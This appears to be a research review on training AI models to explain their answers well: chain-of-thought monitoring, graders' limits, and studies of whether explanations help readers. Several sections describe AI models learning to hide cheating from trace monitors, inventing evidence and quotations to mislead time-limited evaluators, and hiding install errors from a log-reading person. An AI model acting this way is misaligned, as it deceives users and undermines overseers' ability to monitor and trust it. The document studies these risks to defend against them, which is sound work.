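OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out initial guidelines for training its most capable models. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

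Developers read reasoning traces to find out whether a model is, for example, planning to cheat on a task. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the trace mentions cheating, the model can raise its reward by cheating without mentioning it. Rewarding careful-looking reasoning has a similar problem, since the model can learn to write a tidy trace that no longer shows how it reached the answer. Kirchner and colleagues gave this risk as a reason for training a separate translator, and added that training pressure on the trace might also lower accuracy.

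OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored reasoning traces during some of the training of recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with its analysis. So a small amount of grading may do no detectable harm, although accidental grading is different from a reward designed to change how the trace reads.

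Current models also have much less control over their traces than over their answers. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which models had to follow instructions about their traces, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". Across more than 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most below 10%. The same models succeeded 37.8% to 69.3% of the time when the instructions applied to the final output. OpenAI welcomed the result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, because a model that can't reshape its trace would have difficulty disguising it.

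When training for explanation quality, there is good reason to reward the answer rather than the reasoning trace. The answer is the part readers see, and models can already adapt it to instructions. Rewarding the trace could make it less useful for monitoring without directly improving the explanation.

There are also reasons to reward the trace. When the reward covered only the final answer, the 2024 prover's solutions became unintelligible. The same could happen to a trace that no grader reads, which would make it useless for monitoring. Li and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the trace, as did Jang and colleagues, and both groups' models became more accurate. Some products show the trace to users, which makes it part of the explanation.

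The evidence on what happens to an ungraded trace is mixed. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that reinforcement learning at the scale then current did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. The study that The Decoder describes even found that training with verifiable rewards reduced models' control over their traces by more than a factor of ten. But in November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that control, and that stronger base models are better at reasoning without writing a trace. They call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

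Hiding the trace from the grader removes one known cause of misleading traces but isn't enough by itself to keep them informative. Rewarding the answer may still affect the trace, because the same model writes both. Kirchner and colleagues may have seen this kind of spillover when the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. A separate translator avoids this problem because training it doesn't change the solver.

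For most products, the sensible choice is to reward the explanation in the answer and leave the trace out of the reward. Developers can still compare the two during evaluation to find unfaithful explanations. For the $80 question, an explanation would be unfaithful if the answer presented the steps through $60 but the trace contained cancelled percentages, a note that the result was wrong and then a guess of $75. Rewarding agreement between the trace and the answer would again put training pressure on the trace, because the policy could earn the reward by changing the trace to match the answer.

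## Guarding against persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Rewarding the visible explanation helps only if the judge, a person or a reward model, can tell when the answer is wrong. Suppose the item's old price appears only in the shop's price list, which the judge doesn't have. One answer starts from $80, applies the cut and the rise, and gets $75. Another starts from $96, a misreading of the list, and gets $90. The arithmetic is valid in both, so the judge has to rely on something else, such as how confident each answer sounds or whether it quotes the list. A policy can raise its reward by adding these features, and training reinforces them whether or not the price is right.

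### What training favours when the judge can't check

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of this problem. It assumes that people choose between two outputs using the sigmoid formula from the Bradley-Terry model. But a person who sees only part of what happened has to compare the outputs' expected values rather than their true values, and those expectations depend on what the person can see and what they believe about the rest. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore favours the policy whose outputs look best to that person.

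Here is a made-up example for a judge without the price list:

| Answer | True value | Value the judge expects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with two short steps | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, with a page of needless detail | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, with an invented quotation from the list | 0 | 0.8 |

Training would favour the wrong answer. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy scores better by making the judge overestimate it more. If the judge distrusted quotations and expected only 0.4 from the third answer, training would favour the page of detail. That is overjustification, in which a policy does a worse job to stop the judge underestimating it. So a judge who can't check the answer may reward padding as well as errors.

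Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the judge is not actually the best, it must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a log without error messages, the assistant learns to hide the errors.

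### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

We can't tell from the theory how often ordinary training produces convincing errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a policy's answers before and after training.

The researchers used two tasks. QuALITY has questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. APPS has programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a correct program must pass all of a problem's tests.

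The policies were small open models trained with PPO, using one of three rewards:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from people's votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For APPS, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average, so this was a stand-in for human judgement.

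Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the policy had written them. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question. For APPS, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, measured on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

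| | QuALITY, task-specific | QuALITY, general | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

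The evaluators do not seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after training. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The share of evaluators who individually got worse ranged from 71% with the task-specific reward model to 90% on APPS.

The explanations suggest why. Both versions of the policy invented evidence, but the starting version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. That version also sometimes argued for one option and then the other. The trained version argued consistently for its choice, with plausible statistics or selected quotations. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

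The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators found them hard to read and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for true correctness, meaning the right option on QuALITY or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused much of the problem.

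However, the QuALITY arguments from this run were generally unconvincing, because the reward didn't depend on them. Many evaluators chose "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer. A final-answer check can therefore reduce false positives partly by leaving the explanations poor, which a tutor's developer doesn't want.

### What the reward models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly that incentive operates in ordinary RLHF.

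On QuALITY, neither reward model had access to the passage during training. Each received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it couldn't check the argument against the passage.

The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, so the policy saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the correct option, and in about 86% to 88% of cases they did not. When they reran the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. The policy could still learn to write more persuasive explanations, even though it could hardly have learned to answer more accurately.

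The programming task had a milder form of this problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

Chandna and colleagues then trained a policy with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. The improvement is large either way, but the starting point is uncertain because an appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%. A score of 36% on two-option questions suggests that some outputs contained no usable answer.

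But this run differed from the original in other ways. Llama 2 couldn't process whole passages, so the critics used Llama 3.1. They also had the policy give its reasons before choosing an option, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to specify low scores for wrong answers. To separate these changes from the effect of the passage, they removed the passage from the reward model's input again and shortened the policy's copy, while keeping the new model and prompts.

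Accuracy then stayed near chance, which is strong evidence that the missing text had prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly. But the pattern Chandna and colleagues call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return, so missing text alone can't explain why it appeared in the original run. The older model or the original prompts must also have mattered, and the critics did not test these separately.

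Their definition also leaves out Wen and colleagues' greatest worry, that a policy guessing between two options can keep the same accuracy while its arguments for wrong options become more convincing. Only people's judgements would reveal this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. We also don't know how persuasive the 28% of wrong answers in the corrected run were. The critics had limited computing power and tested only one of the three settings.

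Wen and colleagues replied that they used flawed reward models deliberately, because real judges also have too little time and information. They added that common training software cuts inputs short, and that they had not told the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The first author also pointed out that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage. But Chandna and colleagues say those judges had other help, including a tool that checked quotations.

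The study did not make these conditions clear. An appendix omits the passage from the listed inputs of both the reward models and the policy, although the policy received part of it. A reader could easily have assumed that both kinds of model saw the text. *The Policy Cliff*, published before the critique, called the result a powerful real-world demonstration of how a flawed reward can change a model's behaviour.

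That now seems too strong. The evaluators had the passage but little time to check answers against it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy trained against a judge who can't check its answers may learn to fool people in that position, but weak evidence about training with well-informed judges.

Other work suggests the problem isn't confined to this code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's responses, a large increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

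### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators notice a wrong answer more easily when it comes with an explanation. They asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, so they were hard to verify.

The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, both, and a contrastive explanation, in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false. ChatGPT had the same passages when it wrote the explanations, and its ordinary explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

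Across all claims, ordinary explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%, about the same as passages (73%). People took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. The next table separates the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
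| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation of a claim was wrong, people did worse than with no help. Contrastive explanations, which argue both for and against a claim, raised accuracy on these claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the single explanation was right. People usually chose the side that seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, ChatGPT stated in one explanation that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, but correctly put him fifth in the opposing explanation.

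In the table, explanations gain 8 points over passages when they are right and lose 19 when they are wrong, so we estimate that they help more than passages only if more than about 70% of them are right. ChatGPT's were right slightly more often than that. But a developer collecting training labels should care more about the wrong explanations than this average suggests, because training can move the policy towards whichever errors people accept.

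Training may also remove the signs that people use to catch errors. When people saw only a wrong explanation and still judged the claim correctly, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. Wen and colleagues' policy contradicted itself less after training.

Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem either. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43% with both, compared with 35% with the explanation alone and 54% with the passages alone, though neither difference was statistically significant. Each group had only 16 people, and the explanations came from a 2023 model. Newer models should make fewer errors, but they can probably also make those errors more persuasive.

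More recent studies broadly agree about the danger. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations made people trust and accept a model's answers more than they did with the source document alone. Retrieved passages made people accept fewer answers, and sometimes too few. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong.

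### Giving judges the source material

The most basic precaution is to give the judge the evidence needed to tell whether the answer is correct. If the question is about a shop's price list, both the annotator and the reward model should have the list. The developer should check the final text that each model receives, since software can shorten it without warning.

The policy needs the evidence too. A developer can have a person or a strong model check whether each prompt in a sample of the training data, exactly as the policy will see it, can be answered. If many can't, the developer should restore the missing text or remove those prompts. The developer can also keep some of them and reward the policy for saying that it doesn't have enough information.

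*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what to show annotators. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Their automatic fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working without help. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%.

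The researchers therefore sent only those sentences to people and tried ten ways of helping them. Showing people the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the fact-checker too much. Search results and quoted evidence alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Combining the fact-checker with people who had this evidence gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

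The evidence helped people at first but stopped helping as they gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. Developers should therefore keep testing annotators on sentences with known labels, because an early benefit may not last.

Annotators here have to read the explanation to judge it, but they can look at the source first. Software can also mark every quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the source, as Chandna and colleagues assumed in the reward model's instructions for their corrected setup. This would catch the invented quotation from the price list but not a real quotation taken out of context, so the judge still needs the surrounding text.

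### Including fluent wrong answers

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier needed fluent wrong solutions to learn from, and so does a reward model. Its training data should include wrong answers that match correct ones in length, tone and layout, such as this one:

"A 25% cut takes $20 off $80 and leaves $60. The 25% rise applies to $80, so it adds $20. The price is now $80."

The false step is applying the rise to $80. This example, paired with the well-reasoned answer, gives the reward model little to learn from except the reasoning. Developers can write such answers by changing one step of a correct solution, or they can have a model argue for the wrong option, as ChatGPT did in half of each contrastive explanation. The current policy's wrong answers are another good source, especially those the reward model scores highest, but developers need to collect them again as the policy changes.

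The labels should come from known answers, or from experts with enough time to check each answer. If a hurried annotator labels a convincing error as correct, adding that example to the data makes the problem worse. Correct answers should be just as fluent as the wrong ones, or the reward model may learn to penalise good writing.

### Counting false positives separately

Approval counts both the correct and the wrong answers that people accept, so it can rise even when people get worse at judging answers. With Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model, approval rose by only 6 points while the false positive rate rose by 24. If about half of the answers were wrong, the extra false positives alone would have raised approval by 12 points. Since approval rose by less than that, evaluators probably also rejected more of the correct answers.

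A developer should keep a set of questions with known answers out of training and record three figures before and after training: how many of the model's answers are correct, how many of the correct ones evaluators accept, and how many of the wrong ones they accept. The second figure is necessary because an evaluator who rejects everything also accepts no wrong answers. The evaluators should have about as much time and knowledge as the product's users, and they shouldn't know which version of the model wrote an answer.

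It is best to compare false positives on questions that both policies get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, because a better policy makes errors mostly on harder questions, where mistakes are more difficult to spot. The sample also has to be fairly large, since 100 wrong answers leave a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

Human tests are too slow to run at every stage of training, but developers can run a faster version on the reward model. For each question, they compare its scores for a wrong answer from the current policy and a known correct answer. If the wrong answers start to score higher more often, the policy may be learning to exploit the reward model, and the developer should pause training and test the policy on people.

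An automatic detector that reads the policy's internal activations would be more convenient, but the classifier Wen and colleagues trained for this did little better than guessing on their own policy's wrong programs. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code. It may work better on newer models, but a developer should first test it on errors that arose in ordinary training, because deliberately introduced errors may be much easier to detect.

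## Measuring whether an explanation helps its reader

Tests for false positives measure whether people accept wrong answers, but not whether a correct explanation helped them. A student might give full marks to the well-reasoned answer to the $80 question and still get the next percentage problem wrong. To find out whether the explanation helped, the developer has to give the student another problem to solve.

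Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of explanations with results in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They had language models explain how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out about half of the parts that could still be faulty. Three language models rated the explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. After checking for technical errors, the researchers chose explanations from the top-rated quarter.

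The judges scored these explanations higher than those from a single model prompted directly. For two other tasks, they preferred similarly generated explanations to hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

The researchers then tested 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also had the generated explanations, and 42 had brief explanations by experts. They all chose tests for 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference overall.

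Among the 56 people who started well, those with the brief explanations did better on circuits than either other group. Ai and colleagues think that the generated explanations were too complex for the task and that the judges did not penalise this. That is plausible, but it rests on an exploratory analysis of small groups. The main result is still concerning, because explanations that the judges scored well did not measurably help readers.

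### Four tests for readers

A developer has at least four ways to test what readers do with an explanation. Each test needs a comparison group that gets the same material without the explanation, since some readers would have succeeded without it.

| Test | What the reader does | What the comparison group sees | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Decides whether the model's answer is right | The question and the answer | Readers may simply accept more answers, right or wrong |
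| Predicting the model | Says how the model will answer a related question | The original question and the model's answer | The explanation may give away the related answer |
| Solving a new problem | Answers a similar question without help | The practice problem and its correct answer | The new problem may be so similar that readers can adapt the old answer |
| Setting confidence | Gives the probability that the model's answer is right | The answer with a phrase such as "I am sure" | Average confidence may be right even if readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones |

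The contractors who had 45 seconds for each solution and the crowdworkers who checked claims with ChatGPT's explanations were both judging correctness. Readers' accuracy in such tests can depend on how many of the answers are right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, explanations that persuade readers to accept every answer give them 80% accuracy. If only 50 were right, the same readers would score 50%, and the developer would see that the explanations had not helped them judge.

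### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations improve it, but their observers were language models, and people might gain more or less from the same explanations. A developer can run the test on people by showing one group only the question and the model's answer, and showing another group the explanation as well.

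Suppose each group makes 100 predictions, and the first gets 60 right while the second gets 75. The explanation has reduced the errors from 40 to 25, or by 37.5%.

The explanation must not contain the answer that readers are asked to predict. If the answer to the $80 question included "so a $160 item would cost $150", readers could copy that figure without understanding the steps. The developer can avoid this by choosing the related question after the model has written its explanation, and by discarding any explanation that contains the new answer.

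Readers may also predict the model's answers well because they can solve the problem themselves. Anyone who can work out percentages will predict $150 for the $160 item, and will usually be right if the model is good at arithmetic. Questions that the model gets wrong are more informative, because only readers who have seen the $5 rule are likely to predict $155.

The $5 rule would score very well on this test even though it is false. Simulatability is useful for checking faithfulness, but a developer who rewarded it alone could end up with a policy that makes predictable mistakes and explains them clearly.

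### Solving a new problem

The new problem is the most direct test for the student, but it has to differ enough from the practice problem. A student who saw only "$75." could double it and get the right price for a $160 item without knowing why the percentages don't cancel.

A better test problem changes the percentages too. Suppose the price of a $200 item is cut by 10% and then raised by 10%. The cut leaves $180 and the rise adds $18, so the final price is $198. The table shows the answer a student would get by following each of the five explanations literally.

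| Explanation of the $80 price | Student's answer for the $200 item |
|---|---|
| Terse | No method to follow |
| Well-reasoned | $198 |
| Padded | No method to follow |
| Right for a wrong reason | $195 |
| Fluent but wrong | $200 |

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison. People practised high-school mathematics with different kinds of help, then answered new but similar questions without any. The first experiment had 1,200 participants.

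Microsoft's summary of *Math Education with Large Language Models* describes three of the conditions. One group learned whether their answers were right and saw the correct answer if they were wrong. A second group saw GPT-4's ordinary explanation, which in one example was a correct but obscure formula. The third group saw an explanation from GPT-4 when it was instructed to act like a human tutor. In the same example, this explanation suggested picking a value for an unknown number to make the problem easier.

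People learned more from the explanations than from correct answers alone, and the benefit was largest for those who tried the problem before reading the explanation. A developer's test should therefore specify whether readers try the problem first.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. Readers can probably learn a sound method from an explanation that contains arithmetic errors. This should not reassure a developer about the answer in which the percentages cancel, because its method is wrong.

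### Learning from a chatbot or a tutor

More recent experiments test whole study sessions instead of single explanations. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test, and returned about a week later for another test and essay, all without AI.

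| Measure | AI forbidden | Gain with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate test | 56.3% | 7.2 points |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points |

Graders also rated the AI group's first essays higher, but AI had helped write some of them, so the unaided tests were needed to show that students had learned something. Students who mostly had AI write for them handed in better essays in the first session but had lost that advantage in their unaided essays a week later. Those who used AI mainly to explain concepts did better than the group without AI on both tests.

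The students chose how to use AI, so that last comparison may partly reflect differences between the students. The random comparison is stronger evidence, but it measures the effect of having access to a chatbot, and about 30% of the students with access did not use it. Contractor and Reyes cite a less favourable 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a programming library with AI scored substantially worse on a later unaided test.

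*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors. In the study, 2,383 students took two practice tests for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Between the tests, each student spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Tutors saw the student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second. The researchers reversed the order of the tests for some students so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

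Scores rose 6.15 percentage points more with AI tutors than with the videos, or about 1.5 to 2 extra correct answers out of 27. AI tutoring was 0.58 points behind human tutoring, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead. The researchers counted the two as equivalent if this interval stayed within 4.09 points either way, which it did. That margin is generous because it is two-thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos. The quantitative questions also met the criterion on their own, but the verbal ones did not.

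Handshake AI, the company behind the study, recruited the students through its own platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), a trial with 165 pupils in UK schools, also found that AI tutoring worked at least as well as human tutoring. But expert tutors checked every message and could rewrite it, so the result applies to the model and the tutors together.

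*StudentBench* gives another reason to measure learning as well as collect quality ratings. Expert tutors often preferred the lesson plans and practice problems of Anthropic's models, but among the strongest quarter of students in the quantitative section, four of the five largest average gains came with Google's Gemini models. This finding was exploratory, and the gains may not be due to explanations alone, since an hour of tutoring also includes practice and feedback. Kumar and colleagues' design is a better test of whether an explanation works because it changes little besides the explanation.

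### Setting confidence correctly

A reader who can't fully check an answer still has to decide how much to trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o on short general-knowledge questions. For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. For a short answer, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Readers saw the question and the model's explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

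The researchers compared the two kinds of confidence on calibration and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in ten answers, six of which are right, and 60% confident in ten others, five of which are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is their average, 20 points.

A reader can have no calibration error and still be unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones, for example by giving every answer 55% confidence when 55% of them are correct. Discrimination measures how well the reader can tell them apart. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

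| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were right, although the models' probabilities were much more informative about this. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and were mostly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

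In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. The control was only a sentence with no reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones.

Readers were more confident in the answers with short explanations than with the control, and most confident with long ones. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the control, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. If annotators react the same way, a reward model trained on their preferences could learn to reward explanations that produce this misplaced confidence.

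The result may not hold for explanations that readers can check. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects, and 82% of their own answers matched the model's. The models are also old. The researchers assigned the confident and doubtful wording regardless of whether the model was sure, which probably lowered discrimination at every length.

They then looked only at ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. Calibration and discrimination were better in this subset than with the ordinary explanations. The readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because a reader who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right one.

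Changing the tone of an explanation can also change the reasons it gives. One question asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible when they are stuck together. A developer who trains a model to express doubt should check that it doesn't invent reasons for the doubt.

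### Using weak models as readers

Human tests are slow, so some researchers use weaker language models as readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose a measure called transfer utility. They give a weak model the start of a stronger model's reasoning trace and ask it to finish the problem. They repeat this with longer and longer portions of the trace and average the weak model's accuracy over all of them.

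A simplified version has four problems and four portions. We assume that if the weak model solves a problem with one portion, it also solves it with every longer portion.

| Kind of trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole trace | Average | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps at every stage | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Helps only at the end | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
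| States the answer at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A trace that helps throughout gets a higher average than one that helps only at the end. But a trace that gives away the answer immediately gets a perfect average, even if it contains no reasoning.

The researchers therefore also measure how evenly the weak model's first correct answers are spread across the portions. They use entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even and 0 means all first successes come at the same portion. The trace that helps at every stage scores 1 because the weak model solves one new problem at each portion. The leaked answer scores 0 because the weak model solves all four problems at the first portion.

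Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces, one from each of 12 open models on each of 7,033 problems in mathematics, science and logic. The readers were two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers measured transfer on problems that all 12 larger models had solved, so that a model would not score badly just because its answers were wrong.

Transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39 with task accuracy, so more accurate models tended to write traces that helped weak models less. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for transfer utility with an accuracy of 58%.

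This tendency has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, but ranked first and third in transfer, so the abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong. The models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that training for correct answers makes traces less useful to weak readers.

Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68, which raises the question of whether padding raises the score. After the researchers controlled for length, transfer utility still had a correlation of −0.37 with accuracy. When they removed every portion in which the correct answer had already appeared, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, so leaked answers probably don't explain most of the differences.

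In mathematics, traces with higher transfer utility were also easier for weak models to check. When a weak model flagged such a trace as wrong, it was more often correct. On graduate-level science questions, this connection disappeared after the researchers controlled for trace length, perhaps because small models don't know enough science to verify the facts.

### What reward models made of the traces

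Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether reward models give higher scores to traces that help weak readers. They used two ordinary reward models, from AllenAI and Skywork, and a process reward model that scores each step. To keep correctness from affecting the comparison, they used 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved.

For individual traces, the correlations between reward and transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to +0.02, so a developer who chose among these correct traces by reward would gain almost nothing in transfer. When the researchers compared averages for each model and dataset across all the problems, the two ordinary reward models had somewhat larger negative correlations with transfer. These correlations nearly vanished on the shared correct problems, which suggests that accuracy had caused them.

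This is a useful warning, but not a fair test of how reward models score explanations. Developers train ordinary reward models mostly on finished answers, while a trace can run to thousands of tokens and include abandoned attempts. A reward model may reasonably give a low score to a false start, even if it later helps a small model.

Weak models are also an uncertain substitute for people. A small model might continue a familiar pattern without understanding it, and it can easily process 5,000 tokens about one problem. Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that legibility for people could differ.

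A developer can adapt the method to the visible explanation. The weak model would read the explanation of the $80 price and then solve the $200 problem, so the explanation could not simply contain the answer. For comparison, the same model would solve the $200 problem after reading only "$75." If the well-reasoned answer raises the model's accuracy, the developer can test both answers on students before using the weak model's results in training.

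### Which steps mattered to the model

Even an explanation that passes these tests may not show readers what the model relied on. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues tested whether the text of a reasoning trace shows which steps mattered. They stopped a trace after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. They counted a step as mattering if it changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

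One trace contained two very similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second, in which the model found a wrong sign in a point's position, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers trained language models to pick out such steps in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Of the 0.5% of steps that these readers rated most important, 55% to 60% of those in wrong solutions had actually mattered, compared with only 8% to 16% of those in correct solutions. The estimates of importance are noisy, but a perfect reader would still have scored roughly 60% on the wrong solutions and 70% on the correct ones.

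Even after training for the task, these language models could hardly tell which steps mattered in correct mathematics solutions. Du and colleagues did not test people. But the result is a problem for any judge that gives extra credit to the apparent turning point of a correct solution, because that step may have made no difference to the model that wrote it.

A step can also be essential to the argument without changing the policy's chance of reaching its answer. For example, the policy might have answered $75 even without writing "leaves $60". The shop assistant still needs the $60 to check the price, so a developer should reward that step for helping the reader and test faithfulness separately.
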